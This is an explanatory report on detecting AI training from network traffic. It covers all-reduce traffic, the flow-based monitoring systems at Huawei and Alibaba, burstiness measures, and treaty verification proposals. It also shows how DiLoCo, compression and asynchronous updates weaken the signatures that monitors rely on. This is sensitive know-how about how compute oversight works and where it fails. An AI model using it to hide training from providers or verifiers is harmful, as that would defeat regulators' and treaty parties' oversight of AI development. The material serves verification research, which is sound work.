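# How communication-efficient training affects the detection of AI training from network traffic

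## How large models synchronize during training, and who sees the traffic

Communication-efficient training methods train one AI model on several groups of chips while sending far less data between the groups than usual. Engineers developed them so that training could run over slow links, such as those between distant data centers. These methods also affect how well an observer can tell from network traffic alone whether a set of chips is training a model. In ordinary training, the chips exchange large volumes of updates simultaneously and at regular intervals, and a network observer recognizes training by this pattern, called the synchronization signature. Methods that make the exchanges less frequent (as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo does), smaller, or less simultaneous weaken the signature.

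### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these parameters in steps. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that follows text through a training system down to the network cables, divides each step into four phases. In the forward pass, the chips run text through the model's layers to get a prediction for every token (a word or a piece of one). In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first and compute, for each parameter, how the prediction error would change if that parameter moved slightly. Together, these values form the gradient. When a batch of text is too big for the chips' memory, they repeat both passes on smaller portions and add up the gradients. Finally, the update shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers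 the error.

A batch usually holds one million to ten million tokens. A run over a trillion tokens therefore takes between a hundred thousand and a million steps, and the traffic from one step recurs that many times.

A single chip is too slow and has too little memory to train a large model. Avesani and colleagues measured about 105,000 tokens per second when they trained a model of about 125 million parameters, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on one NVIDIA L40S. They estimate, in a calculation they call highly simplified, that the same chip would take more than three years to train a model with ten times the parameters on a trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and training typically needs four to ten times that much memory.

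### Data parallelism and the all-reduce

The most direct way to shorten training is data parallelism, which means training several copies of one model on different data and combining their updates. A worker is a group of chips that holds one copy and synchronizes internally at every step; for a small model it can be a single chip. Each worker runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch, so its gradient reflects only that share. If each worker applied only its own gradient, the copies would drift apart from the first step, and the developer would end up with many models, each trained on a fraction of the data. The workers must therefore average their gradients before each update, so that every copy makes the same change and all of them stay identical. Communication-efficient methods relax this requirement in different ways.

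The averaging is the job of an all-reduce, a collective operation that sums or averages data held by many chips and gives every chip the result. Its cost in traffic depends on how the software arranges it. Call the number of workers M and the size of the gradient G. If every worker simply sent its gradient to all the others, each would send (M − 1) × G. Software for large gradients commonly uses a ring instead. It cuts the gradient into M pieces, and each worker passes one piece at a time to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After M − 1 rounds each worker holds one finished piece. The finished pieces then travel round the ring for another M − 1 rounds, until everyone has them all. Each worker has sent 2(M − 1) pieces of size G/M, so

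volume sent per worker = 2(M − 1)/M × G

Avesani and colleagues consider eight GPUs, each holding a full copy of the GPT-2-like model. The gradient is 256 megabytes at two bytes per value. According to the formula, each GPU sends 448 megabytes per step, compared with about 1.8 gigabytes under the naive scheme.

With two workers the factor in front of G is 1, and it approaches 2 as the number of workers grows. An observer who measures the volume leaving one worker in a step can therefore learn a good deal about the size of the model but very little about the number of workers. The total over the whole network, 2(M − 1) × G, does however grow with the number of workers. For a model of 100 billion parameters, each worker sends at most 400 gigabytes per step, although a worker made up of many chips spreads that over many links.

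The timing of the traffic matters as much as its volume. At the measured speed, each GPU in the example takes a little over 0.6 seconds to process its 65,536 tokens before it joins the all-reduce. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, the 448 megabytes would then take about 36 milliseconds, and the link would be nearly idle for the rest of the step. Real clusters are messier, but engineers at Meta, cited by Avesani and colleagues, similarly describe training traffic as predictable and repetitive, with few connections and on-off bursts on a scale of milliseconds. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), an expired working draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, also describes a few large flows that start simultaneously.

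Two other ways of dividing the work add more traffic. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across several chips, which must combine their partial results several times per layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers, and the chips pass intermediate results to their neighbors. Large runs combine both with data parallelism, and operators place each according to how much delay it tolerates. According to Fressancourt and colleagues, tensor parallelism tolerates delays of tens of microseconds, pipeline parallelism tens of milliseconds, and data parallelism several hundred milliseconds. Operators therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism inside one machine and let the other two cross the network. When a run spans long distances, the data-parallel exchange between copies of the model is the natural one to send over the long links, because it tolerates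 the most delay.

The single burst per step is also a simplification. Some training software saves memory by splitting the parameters among the data-parallel chips. Each chip must then collect the parameters it lacks before the forward pass and again before the backward pass. For one such scheme, ZeRO-3, Avesani and colleagues report about one and a half times the ordinary traffic volume, in three exchanges per step. The traffic still repeats every step, but its pattern within each step is different.

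### Why inference looks different

Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. It needs only the forward pass, with no gradient or update, so two copies that serve different users do not need to synchronize. Similarly, Fressancourt and colleagues note that organizations that train a model jointly can each use their own copy afterward without further collaboration.

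A large model is spread across several chips during inference as well as training, and those chips constantly exchange intermediate results. An observer right next to them would therefore see heavy traffic in both cases. The difference is in the traffic between copies of the model, where training sends gradients the size of the model and inference sends little more than the input and output text, at a few bytes per token.

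Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base a proposal on this gap. Chips would be placed in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a connection to the outside that is fast enough for inference tokens but too slow for training gradients. This interconnect limit works only as long as training needs a faster connection than the limit allows.

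### Three observers

The conclusions an observer can draw from traffic depend on their observation boundary, the set of links whose traffic they can measure. Three kinds of observer matter here, and they do not all want the same thing from workload classification, which means deciding from outside measurements what sort of job a set of chips is running. No one has established a reliable method for this, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both workload classification and compute workload verification as unsolved problems.

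A cloud provider has the widest view of the traffic because it runs both the machines it rents to customers and the switches between them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, somewhat as banks do in the control of money laundering. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and, where the rules demand it, cut customers off. They already collect much of the data this would require. In six interviews for the paper, commercial providers said they often measure the activity of customers' machines and clusters to optimize their services. Providers also gather data on network use between machines for maintenance. They do not normally inspect a customer's code or data.

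Avesani and colleagues note that the connections inside a machine are hard to inspect without special equipment, but standard tools can often capture training traffic that crosses an Ethernet network between machines. A provider can therefore see most of the exchange between workers, but not most tensor-parallel traffic.

The provider would use classification mainly to meet a reporting duty. Suppose a law requires a report on every training run above some number of operations. Billing records show the number of chips and the hours of use, which set an upper limit on the computation any one job can have used. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and they consider the billing data very hard for a customer to falsify. But the same chip-hours could have gone into one large training run, many small ones, or months of answering users, and classification has to distinguish between these.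 In the process Heim and colleagues sketch, the customer declares what it is running, the provider checks the declaration automatically, and people follow up the doubtful cases.

Their case study was United States Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its thresholds are an example of such a duty and not current American law. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names both the order and the European Union's AI Act, which remains law, as policies with a compute threshold for reporting. The order also required owners of very large clusters to report them, but it counted a cluster only if its network ran faster than 100 gigabits per second. The drafters treated fast links as a sign of serious training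 capacity, an assumption that communication-efficient methods weaken.

Accurate classification is hard for this observer. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told AI workloads of ten model architectures apart with 95 percent accuracy, using measurements of the machines rather than network flows. They doubt that the classifiers would do as well in commercial data centers, because the researchers behind them had mostly produced the labeled workloads themselves, on few hardware configurations. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when false alarms go to a regulator. Several leading developers also own their data centers or have close financial ties to the provider. Heim and colleagues see strong incentives for false reporting in such arrangements, which no classifier can fix, and think they call for outside scrutiny.

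An outside verifier, acting for another government or an international body, sees less and has to be more suspicious. Scher and Thiergart consider two states, such as the United States and China, that agree not to conduct training runs above a certain size, and each expects the other to be able to cheat. The verifier must establish that known chips are not taking part in such a run. It may have physical access to a site but no access to the code. Under an interconnect limit, it watches the links between groups of chips and cannot see anything inside a group.

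The boundary between groups is a good place to monitor for ordinary data-parallel training. If each group holds a worker, the all-reduce has to cross the boundary at every step, and inference produces no similar traffic. A run that fits inside one group crosses no boundary, but a group of 128 chips cannot train a very large model in a reasonable time. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which chips in a fixed set communicate freely with one another but only slowly with anything outside it. They say decentralized training is the development that would weaken this arrangement most, since better methods could coordinate a large run over the slow connections. Scher and Thiergart also worry that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might combine for a forbidden run, and think verifiers may therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

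The two purposes also differ in which errors are acceptable. A provider that flags too many innocent customers becomes useless to the regulator and unpopular with its clients. One large undetected run may defeat the purpose of an agreement between rivals, so the parties might well accept a number of unnecessary inspections to prevent it.

The observer with the least information sees only internet links. It could be a network operator, or a government looking for undeclared training, whose purpose is closer to that of the outside verifier. Fressancourt and colleagues point out that centralized training need not use the internet, because it can run inside one data center or among a few connected by private lines. Inference for the public must use it. During conventional training, this observer would see data arriving and perhaps some administrative traffic, but not the synchronization signature.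 Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one.

Communication-efficient training could even help this last observer. A method that makes it practical to train over the public internet puts some of the traffic between workers on links that carried none before, although this traffic is lighter than the all-reduce inside a data center. By contrast, the provider at its switches and the verifier at the edge of a group of chips may lose part of the signature they can see today. The open question is which parts of the signature each observer loses when workers communicate less.

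## What network monitoring measures in ordinary training runs

Operators of large training platforms already reconstruct training runs from network traffic to find faults. In a conventional run, the chips wait for one another at every step, so a single slow chip or bad cable can hold up the whole job, and the operator has to find the cause without looking at the customer's code. Their monitoring systems show how much a cloud provider can learn from ordinary training traffic and provide a baseline for judging methods that communicate less.

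### Rebuilding a run from flow records

One such system has been running since October 2024 on a Huawei production platform. It uses flow records, which typically give the sender, receiver, time and size of each transfer but none of its content. It first groups chips that exchange flows, since chips working on the same model have to communicate.

This first step produces too many groups because of how training clusters connect their machines. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement on a similar platform at Alibaba Cloud. A machine usually holds eight chips, each with its own network card. The first card of every machine connects to one switch, the second card to another, and so on. When chip 1 in one machine has data for chip 2 in another, the data first move over a fast internal link to chip 2 in the sending machine, then cross the network. Chips in different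 positions therefore exchange almost no flows, and one job can look like eight. The Huawei system merges the groups that belong to the same job, using the physical topology to identify which chips are in which machines.

The system then splits the traffic into training steps using change-point detection, a statistical method that finds when the pattern in a series of measurements changes. Within each step, it uses flow size to separate data-parallel from pipeline traffic. Pipeline transfers carry intermediate results for equal portions of the batch, so their sizes repeat. Data-parallel transfers carry gradients, and their sizes depend on how the software divides up the parameters. The system can then use the sorted flows to rebuild a timeline of when each chip was computing and when it was communicating.

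The system recognized all of the jobs from one-minute windows of traffic, and its timelines were off by less than 0.3 percent. Liu and colleagues give 30 seconds as a typical step length on their platform. For a step of that length, the error is less than a tenth of a second, and a one-minute window covers only two steps. Such a short window is enough because recognizing a job depends mainly on which devices communicate with each other, and a single step reveals most of that.

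These numbers are weak evidence of how well the system can tell training from inference. The platform hosted training jobs, so "recognizing a job" meant assigning chips to the right training run, not deciding whether a job was training at all. The result therefore can't be used to derive a false-alarm rate for inference customers, which is the rate a regulator would need most.

### Periodic bursts on a production platform

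Alibaba Cloud's system, SkeletonHunter, gives a more detailed picture of the traffic. Alibaba's platform has more than 40,000 chips and runs about 2,000 training tasks at a time. Customers work in containers, isolated software environments that bundle their code and data, and the provider cannot see which models they are training or how they have divided the work. To test the network paths that each task actually uses, Liu and colleagues had to infer the division of work from outside the containers.

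The paper plots the traffic of one typical training container over 15 minutes. The container's network cards show periodic bursts of up to 15 gigabits per second, with little or no traffic in between. The paper attributes the bursts to all copies of the model exchanging their updates at the end of each step, usually through an all-reduce. The provider recorded this synchronization signature in a commercial setting with its routine measurements.

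The system uses a short-time Fourier transform to measure how strong each frequency is in successive slices of each card's traffic. It then groups cards with similar frequencies. Cards that hold the same part of the model in different copies do the same work on different data, so their traffic bursts follow the same cycle. The number of cards in a group therefore equals the number of copies. To keep the grouping plausible, the system also looks for groups of about the same size and never puts two cards from one machine in the same group. It infers the order of the pipeline stages from small time shifts, because cards in an earlier stage send their bursts before cards in a later one.

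If a task on 512 chips trains eight copies of a model, matching burst cycles across cards should sort the cards into 64 groups of eight. This matching can therefore reveal the number of workers, which the volume of traffic leaving one worker does not.

Liu and colleagues also found that each card communicates with few others. In a 512-card task with eight copies, eight pipeline stages and eight-way tensor parallelism, each card could reach 64 destinations through the wiring but communicated with only nine, which is consistent with seven counterparts in the other copies plus two neighboring pipeline stages. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few specialized parts of the model, divide the work differently, so their traffic pattern is different, but it is also sparse. For tasks with 2,048 cards, knowing the likely partners reduced test messages per round from about 60,000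 to about 2,600.

Over six months the system found network failures with a precision of 98.2 percent and a recall of 99.3 percent. These figures cover only broken connections, not how accurately the system recognized training. The system also had information that many observers lack, because the provider's records listed which containers belonged to each task and how many chips each task had. The Huawei system, by contrast, had to work out each job's membership from the flows. A verifier who did not trust the operator could not rely on records like the provider's.

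According to the paper, the inference can fail when customers start a cluster only to debug a model or a communication library, because their traffic need not follow the usual pattern. It can also fail when new ways of dividing the work produce patterns that the system does not know. Many tasks are short, with more than half of the containers lasting less than an hour, but at 30 seconds per step, even half an hour contains 60 repetitions.

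### Burstiness depends on the window

The 15 gigabits per second that Liu and colleagues report is an average over one second, the finest resolution of their production monitoring. They say the true peak is close to the card's full speed, which is 200 or 400 gigabits per second in the cluster they evaluated. At those speeds, a card could send that second's traffic in about 40 to 75 milliseconds, so monitoring at a finer resolution would have shown a much taller and narrower burst.

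Any statement about burstiness therefore needs a time scale. Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, provide one by defining the peak-to-mean ratio as a function of window length. Let A(t) be the number of bytes sent up to time t. For a window of length τ, take the largest amount sent in any such window during the recording:

E(τ) = maximum over t of [A(t + τ) − A(t)]

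The peak-to-mean ratio compares this with the amount that the average rate would produce in the same time:

PtM(τ) = E(τ) / (average rate × τ)

In an idealized run, a worker sends one burst of length b at constant speed in every step of length T. For windows no longer than the burst, the ratio is T/b. When the window length τ is between b and T, the busiest window contains exactly one whole burst, and the ratio is T/τ. The ratio falls to 1 when the window is as long as a step, because every such window contains the same amount of traffic. A slightly longer window can contain two bursts, which raises the ratio toward 2, but the ratio settles near 1 for windows that span many steps.

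In the earlier GPT-2-like example, each step takes about 0.66 seconds: a little over 0.6 seconds of computation, then a burst of traffic lasting about 36 milliseconds. The peak-to-average ratio is about 18 in windows of up to 36 milliseconds and between 6 and 7 in windows of 100 milliseconds. In one-minute windows it is almost exactly 1, so a monitor that records only one-minute averages would show steady traffic.

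Luangsomboon and colleagues measured training traffic on a small testbed with four computers and one switch. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, and recorded packets with nanosecond accuracy. In one experiment, three workers sent their gradients to a fourth machine, which combined them. Each worker's traffic averaged about 340 megabits per second, but the ratio of its peak rate to its mean rate exceeded 100:1 in windows shorter than a millisecond and was still around 60:1 at 5 milliseconds. In a second experiment, all four machines were workers and combined their gradients with a ring all-reduce. The ratio for one worker again started above 100:1, but it fell below 40:1 in windows longer than 3 milliseconds because the ring cuts the gradient into smaller pieces.

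The recordings are detailed enough to show the rounds of a ring all-reduce. With four workers, the algorithm needs six rounds, and each worker's traffic shows six bursts for the layer examined. The recordings also show the layers of the model. The software ran a separate all-reduce for each layer, starting from the last, and the last layers of ResNet-50 are the largest. Transmission rates were therefore high at the start of every training step and then fell almost like a staircase.

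Whether bursts look simultaneous also depends on the length of the measurement window. When the workers sent their gradients to a central machine, their bursts appeared to coincide, but at a resolution of 100 microseconds no two workers were transmitting at the same time, because the software made them take turns in a fixed order. In the ring, the transmissions overlapped in most rounds. A monitor that looks for simultaneous bursts needs windows long enough to include every worker's turn but short enough to separate one step from the next.

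The 60:1 ratio should not be used as a threshold for detecting language-model training, because it was measured on a small testbed without GPUs, using a model that is tiny by current standards. Luangsomboon and colleagues expect GPUs to make the traffic burstier, since GPUs shorten the computation between exchanges while the volume stays the same. They leave open how other kinds of model and other ways of combining gradients would change the pattern. The definition of the ratio is more useful than this particular value, because it allows recordings from different networks to be compared as long as the windows are the same.

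### What coarse monitoring shows of language-model training

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports measurements from a cluster of 800 NVIDIA H100 chips in Japan. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a project there continued the training of two existing language models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, on medical text. During the busiest minute of a job on 64 machines, each network port carried about 22.6 gigabytes per second. During the busiest minute of a job on 32 machines, the busiest ports carried 18.9 gigabytes per second. Each port can carry a nominal 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

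These are averages over about 60 seconds, which smooth out bursts shorter than a second, yet they are several times higher than the one-second peak in Alibaba's example. An observer could not set one traffic level that separates training from everything else, because two ordinary training jobs can differ this much. Traffic also varied between ports within a job. In the 32-machine job, two of the eight ports on the busiest machine carried only about 8 gigabytes per second.

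Much more traffic stayed inside the machines than crossed the network. When network traffic peaked in the 64-machine job, each chip exchanged an average of 502 gigabytes per second over the internal links, more than 20 times the rate on a network port. In the smaller job, the internal traffic was about six times the peak port rate. A provider that monitors only its switches cannot see this internal traffic.

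Switch counters also add up everything that passes through the switch, so Konishi and colleagues could not assign their readings to individual jobs. During the peak of the 32-machine job, a second job on six machines was using the same part of the network and inflated the totals, even though the cluster was reserved for a single project. In a commercial cloud with many customers, a monitor would have to separate the jobs, as the Huawei system does with its flow records, before it could look for a rhythm in any of them.

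Monitoring the network between machines would miss most jobs but still cover most of the computation, at least in a project like this one. About 77 percent of the jobs ran on a single machine and would have produced no training traffic between machines, but they used only 1.8 percent of the chip time. Jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3 percent of all jobs and used 73.3 percent of the chip time.

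Konishi and colleagues also ran a standard benchmark that trains a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, and profiled one chip in the first pipeline stage. On 256 chips, pipeline transfers took up 91 percent of the communication time and the data-parallel all-reduce took up 3.8 percent. On 512 chips, the shares were 89 and 4.6 percent. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the communication took place while the chip was computing.

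The benchmark's traffic was more complicated than silence followed by one burst, because the model was divided into 16 pipeline stages whose transfers crossed the network throughout the step. An observer between the machines would have seen the all-reduce mixed with much other traffic, and would have needed something like the Huawei system's sorting by flow size to isolate it. An observer at the boundary between whole copies of the model could isolate it more easily, because pipeline transfers stay within a copy. The shares are of time, not bytes, so they can't be used to compare the size of the all-reduce with that of the pipeline traffic.

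### Inference also uses all-reduce

Detecting an all-reduce is not enough to identify training, because inference can produce them too. In *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2025) ran inference with DeepSeek V3, a large open-source language model, on 16 H100 chips in two machines and sent it eight queries. The chips performed more than 600,000 all-reduces, or about 75,000 per query, and about 3,000 all-gathers, in which every chip collects the pieces of data that the others hold.

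All-reduce was the dominant operation because one copy of the model occupied all 16 chips, which had to combine their partial results layer by layer to generate each new token. It was also the dominant operation in the training and fine-tuning jobs that Gupta and colleagues examined, so neither its presence nor its share of all operations identifies training.

The size of the transfers is more informative. Gupta and colleagues report that training and fine-tuning produced much larger transfers than inference, because they send updates to the model's parameters. They collected their data by adding logging to NVIDIA's communication library, which runs on the customer's side, so they knew the type and size of every operation. A network observer would have to infer both from packets or flow records, and would see very little of the inference traffic because almost all of it stayed inside the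 machines.

In the study, only a handful of the 16 chips communicated with each other during inference, the same sparse pattern as in training and fine-tuning. The small, stable set of partners that helps Alibaba and Huawei map a job is therefore not specific to training, which also makes it a weaker test.

### Features available to a classifier

The direction of traffic could provide a test for training that does not depend on the all-reduce. In a pipeline, intermediate results travel from early layers to later ones, and during training the backward pass sends gradients of about the same size in the opposite direction. Inference only returns each new token to the start of the pipeline, which takes a few bytes. Scher and Thiergart list a check based on this difference, in which a data center would declare which chips hold early layers and which hold later ones, and the network would allow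 data to flow only forward. They think this would probably require custom networking equipment, and they do not know how easily an operator could evade it.

Symmetry is less clear-cut in other parts of the network. Tensor-parallel chips exchange data in both directions during inference as well as training. In a ring all-reduce with more than two workers, each worker sends as much as it receives, but it sends to one neighbor and receives from the other. The traffic is therefore symmetric when measured at a worker's port but one-way when measured between two neighbors. The port figures from SAKURAONE add the two directions together, so they cannot show whether traffic is symmetric.

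Six features of ordinary training traffic are thus available to a classifier, and low-communication methods do not affect them all equally:

- Volume is the total amount of data sent over a period. The interconnect limit that Scher and Thiergart propose relies on it. Konishi and colleagues measured volume in production but did not use it to classify jobs.
- Burst size is the amount of data in one exchange. The Huawei system relies on the closely related size of individual flows to separate data-parallel from pipeline traffic, and Gupta and colleagues use transfer size to contrast training with inference.
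- Period is the time from one exchange to the next. The Huawei system needs it to divide a run into steps, and Liu and colleagues extract it with their frequency analysis.
- Simultaneity means that many cards burst together or at a fixed offset. Liu and colleagues rely on it to count the copies of a model and put the pipeline stages in order.
- Stable communication partners are the basis of the Huawei system's grouping, and Liu and colleagues use the same regularity to decide which paths to test. This feature helps to find the chips in a job more than to identify what the job is.
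- Two-way symmetry plays a part only in Scher and Thiergart's proposal for one-way traffic. None of the measurement studies relies on it, so its value in practice is unknown.

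## How the three kinds of method work and what traffic each leaves

Local SGD and DiLoCo make workers exchange updates less often, gradient compression makes each update smaller, and asynchronous training lets a worker send its update without waiting for the others. Recent systems combine all three methods.

### Fewer exchanges: local SGD and DiLoCo

In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of the training step), the workers start from the same parameters. Each then takes H steps alone on its own data, where H is the synchronization interval. The workers average their parameters, which have diverged during those steps, and start the next H steps from the average.

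DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, refines the averaging. In the algorithm that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DiLoCo*, one round has five parts:

1. Every worker copies the shared parameters, θ.
2. It takes H inner steps on its own share of the data with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give every parameter its own step size.
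3. It subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with. The difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, is its pseudo-gradient.
4. An all-reduce averages the pseudo-gradients of all workers into a single Δ.
5. Every worker applies the same outer step to θ, treating Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient.

If the outer step simply subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the average of the workers' parameters, as in local SGD. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which keeps a running total m of past pseudo-gradients and so moves further in directions on which successive rounds agree. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, write it as

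new m = βm + Δ

new θ = θ − ε[β²m + (1 + β)Δ]

Here ε is the outer learning rate, and β, a number between 0 and 1, determines how long earlier rounds keep affecting the update. After the all-reduce, every worker has all the numbers it needs for this step, so the momentum takes up memory but adds no traffic.

In their main experiment, Douillard, Feng and colleagues used eight workers and an interval of H = 500 inner steps. Each worker took 64,000 inner steps but exchanged updates only 128 times, whereas ordinary data parallelism would have needed 64,000 exchanges. Each exchange was still full-size because a pseudo-gradient, like a gradient, has one value for every parameter. The workers also still exchanged at the same point in their step count. DiLoCo therefore divides the average volume by H and makes the time between exchanges H times longer, but an observer between the workers would still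 see full-size, simultaneous bursts.

### Streaming DiLoCo

Full-size bursts are also a problem for developers, because workers either need a fast link that is idle most of the time or have to stop while the exchange crosses a slow one. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) address this with three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*.

The workers divide the model into fragments and exchange them in turn. Each fragment is still exchanged every H steps, but at staggered times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the workers exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. In the main experiments, each fragment has three layers spread through the depth of the model, so a 24-layer model has eight fragments and the largest exchange is an eighth of the full size. The total volume stays the same.

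Fragments are fixed at three layers, so deeper models have more of them and exchange them more often. In a simulation by Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, a model with 24 layers exchanges a fragment every 11 steps, one with 48 layers every 5 steps, and one with 108 layers every 2 steps. A step of the largest model takes 4.9 seconds, so its exchanges are about ten seconds apart, which is shorter than a single step in some ordinary training runs. As models grow, the time between exchanges therefore becomes less useful for distinguishing this method from ordinary training, although its bursts are much smaller.

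The second change overlaps computation with communication. A worker sends its part of the exchange and keeps training while the data travel. One or more steps later, it receives the result and mixes the updated fragment with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. A transfer can therefore take a whole step without delaying training.

Finally, the workers send each value in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. This rounds every value to plus or minus a power of two. The receiver adds the values at 32-bit precision so that rounding errors do not build up in the sum.

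The simulation separates the effects of these changes. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it gives the link speed that would keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time:

| Method | Link speed needed (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 391 |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 49 |
| With fragments | 11 |
| With fragments and overlap | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit values | 1.1 |

Fragments and overlap reduce the required speed from 49 to 5.2 gigabits per second without reducing the amount of traffic. For two workers and 16-bit values, traffic averages about 3.3 gigabits per second in all three DiLoCo versions without 4-bit values. This traffic comes in short bursts with long gaps on a link of 49 gigabits per second, but it keeps a link of 5.2 gigabits per second busy nearly two-thirds of the time, and much of the on-off pattern disappears.

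The traffic pattern depends as much on the speed of the link as on the algorithm. Overlap lets the software tolerate a slow transfer but does not make it send slowly, so on a fast link the fragments would still appear as short, separate bursts.

### Smaller updates

Compression shrinks what the workers send without changing when they send it, whether they send gradients at every step or pseudo-gradients every H steps. The compression ratio, c, is the size of the uncompressed update divided by the size of what a worker sends.

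Quantization stores each value in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 gives a compression ratio of 4, and the maximum, at one bit per value, is 16. The practical limit is lower. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that 4-bit updates worked about as well as 16-bit ones, but they rejected 2-bit and 1-bit updates because the model learned far less well.

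Sparsification can go much further because it leaves out most of the values. In top-k sparsification, each worker picks the k values with the largest magnitude and sends them with their positions, so that the receiver knows which parameters they belong to. In a model with 70 billion parameters, each position takes 37 bits. If a worker sends 1 percent of its values at 16 bits each, the positions take up more space than the values, and the compression ratio is about 30 instead of 100.

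SparseLoCo, which applies top-k sparsification to pseudo-gradients, reduces this overhead. In the 72-billion-parameter training run described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), the software divides each matrix into 64-by-64 blocks and picks the largest values in each block. A position within a block of 4,096 values takes only 12 bits, which would raise the ratio in the example to about 57.

Leaving out 99 percent of the values would discard most of the update if the workers did not keep track of them. They do this with error feedback, a buffer in which each worker stores what it has not yet sent. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives the rule for SparseLoCo. With e for the buffer, γ for a decay factor and Q for quantization, each round has three operations:

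e ← γe + Δ

message = Q(top-k(e))

e ← e − message

Suppose the pseudo-gradient contains the values 5 and 2 in every round, the worker can send only one value per round, γ is 1, and there is no quantization. In the first round, the worker sends 5 and keeps 2 in its buffer. In the second, the buffer contains 5 and 4, and the worker sends 5 again. In the third, it contains 5 and 6, so the worker sends 6, which is the full sum of the smaller value over three rounds, though part of it arrives late. *Covenant-72B* describes this as sparsification without loss of information, but that is true only if γ is 1, because a lower γ shrinks old remainders.

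Error feedback changes which values a worker sends from round to round, but not how many. If every block contributes the same number of values, all messages should be the same size. The bursts become smaller, but a classifier based on repeated transfers of equal size would still detect them.

Low-rank approximation works because the product of two thin matrices can often approximate a layer's gradient, which is itself a matrix. A matrix with m rows and n columns has m × n values, while its two factors of rank r have only r(m + n). For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and a rank of 4, that is about 65,500 values instead of 67 million, a compression ratio of roughly 1,000. In PowerSGD, which Douillard, Donchev and colleagues cite as an example, the workers multiply their gradients by the same thin matrix. They can then add up the products with an ordinary all-reduce, which is harder with sparse updates.

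### Why sparse updates often cannot use an ordinary all-reduce

According to *S2 Reducer* (2021), an all-reduce can handle only data that workers can add together. In a ring all-reduce, each worker adds its own values to the sum it receives, so the workers' values must line up. Full gradients meet this condition, but with top-k sparsification each worker picks its own positions. If one worker sends values for parameters 3 and 90 and its neighbor has values for 12 and 41, the partial sum already contains four values, and it can grow with every worker it passes. Engineers call this problem fill-in, and according to *Near-Optimal Sparse Allreduce for Distributed Deep Learning* (2022), it quickly uses up the savings from sparsification.

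The workers could avoid the problem by all sending the positions with the largest combined values. But *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) notes that those positions are hard to find without first computing the combined gradient, which is the purpose of the exchange.

Implementations therefore commonly use an all-gather, after which every worker adds up the collected lists itself. *Towards Scalable Distributed Training of Deep Learning on Public Cloud Clusters* (2020) describes two such operations per exchange, one for the values and one for the positions. In a ring of M workers, each worker sends its own list and forwards those of the others, so

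volume sent per worker = (M − 1) × G/c

where G is again the size of the full gradient. Compared with an ordinary all-reduce, the traffic falls by a factor of 2c/M, not c. With two workers the two factors are the same, but with eight workers the reduction is only a quarter of the nominal compression ratio. When the number of workers reaches 2c, the sparse exchange carries as much traffic as the uncompressed one. A verifier who estimates traffic from a published compression ratio could therefore expect far too little.

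Some methods avoid this. *Near-Optimal Sparse Allreduce* presents an algorithm that moves fewer than 6k values regardless of the number of workers. *An All-Reduce Compatible Top-K Compressor for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning* (2025) compares two methods that keep the ordinary all-reduce. In one, all workers send the same randomly chosen entries. In the other, which the paper proposes, the workers first agree on which entries to send through a small exchange. With this second method, an observer might see a pattern of a small transfer before each larger one.

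### Updates without waiting

In DiLoCo, a worker that finishes early has to wait for the slowest. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues studied an asynchronous version in which a central server holds the shared model. A worker reads the model, takes its inner steps and sends its pseudo-gradient to the server, which applies it immediately. Other workers are still training from older versions, so their updates will be stale when they arrive. An update's staleness is the number of other updates the server has applied since the worker last read the model.

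Asynchrony alone doesn't reduce the frequency or size of the exchanges. In every round, a worker sends an update of size G and receives a model of the same size. In a ring of eight workers, it would transfer 1.75 × G in each direction. Traffic per worker is somewhat lower with a server, but the server's connection carries the traffic of all the workers. The main benefit for the network is that this connection no longer has to handle all of them at once.

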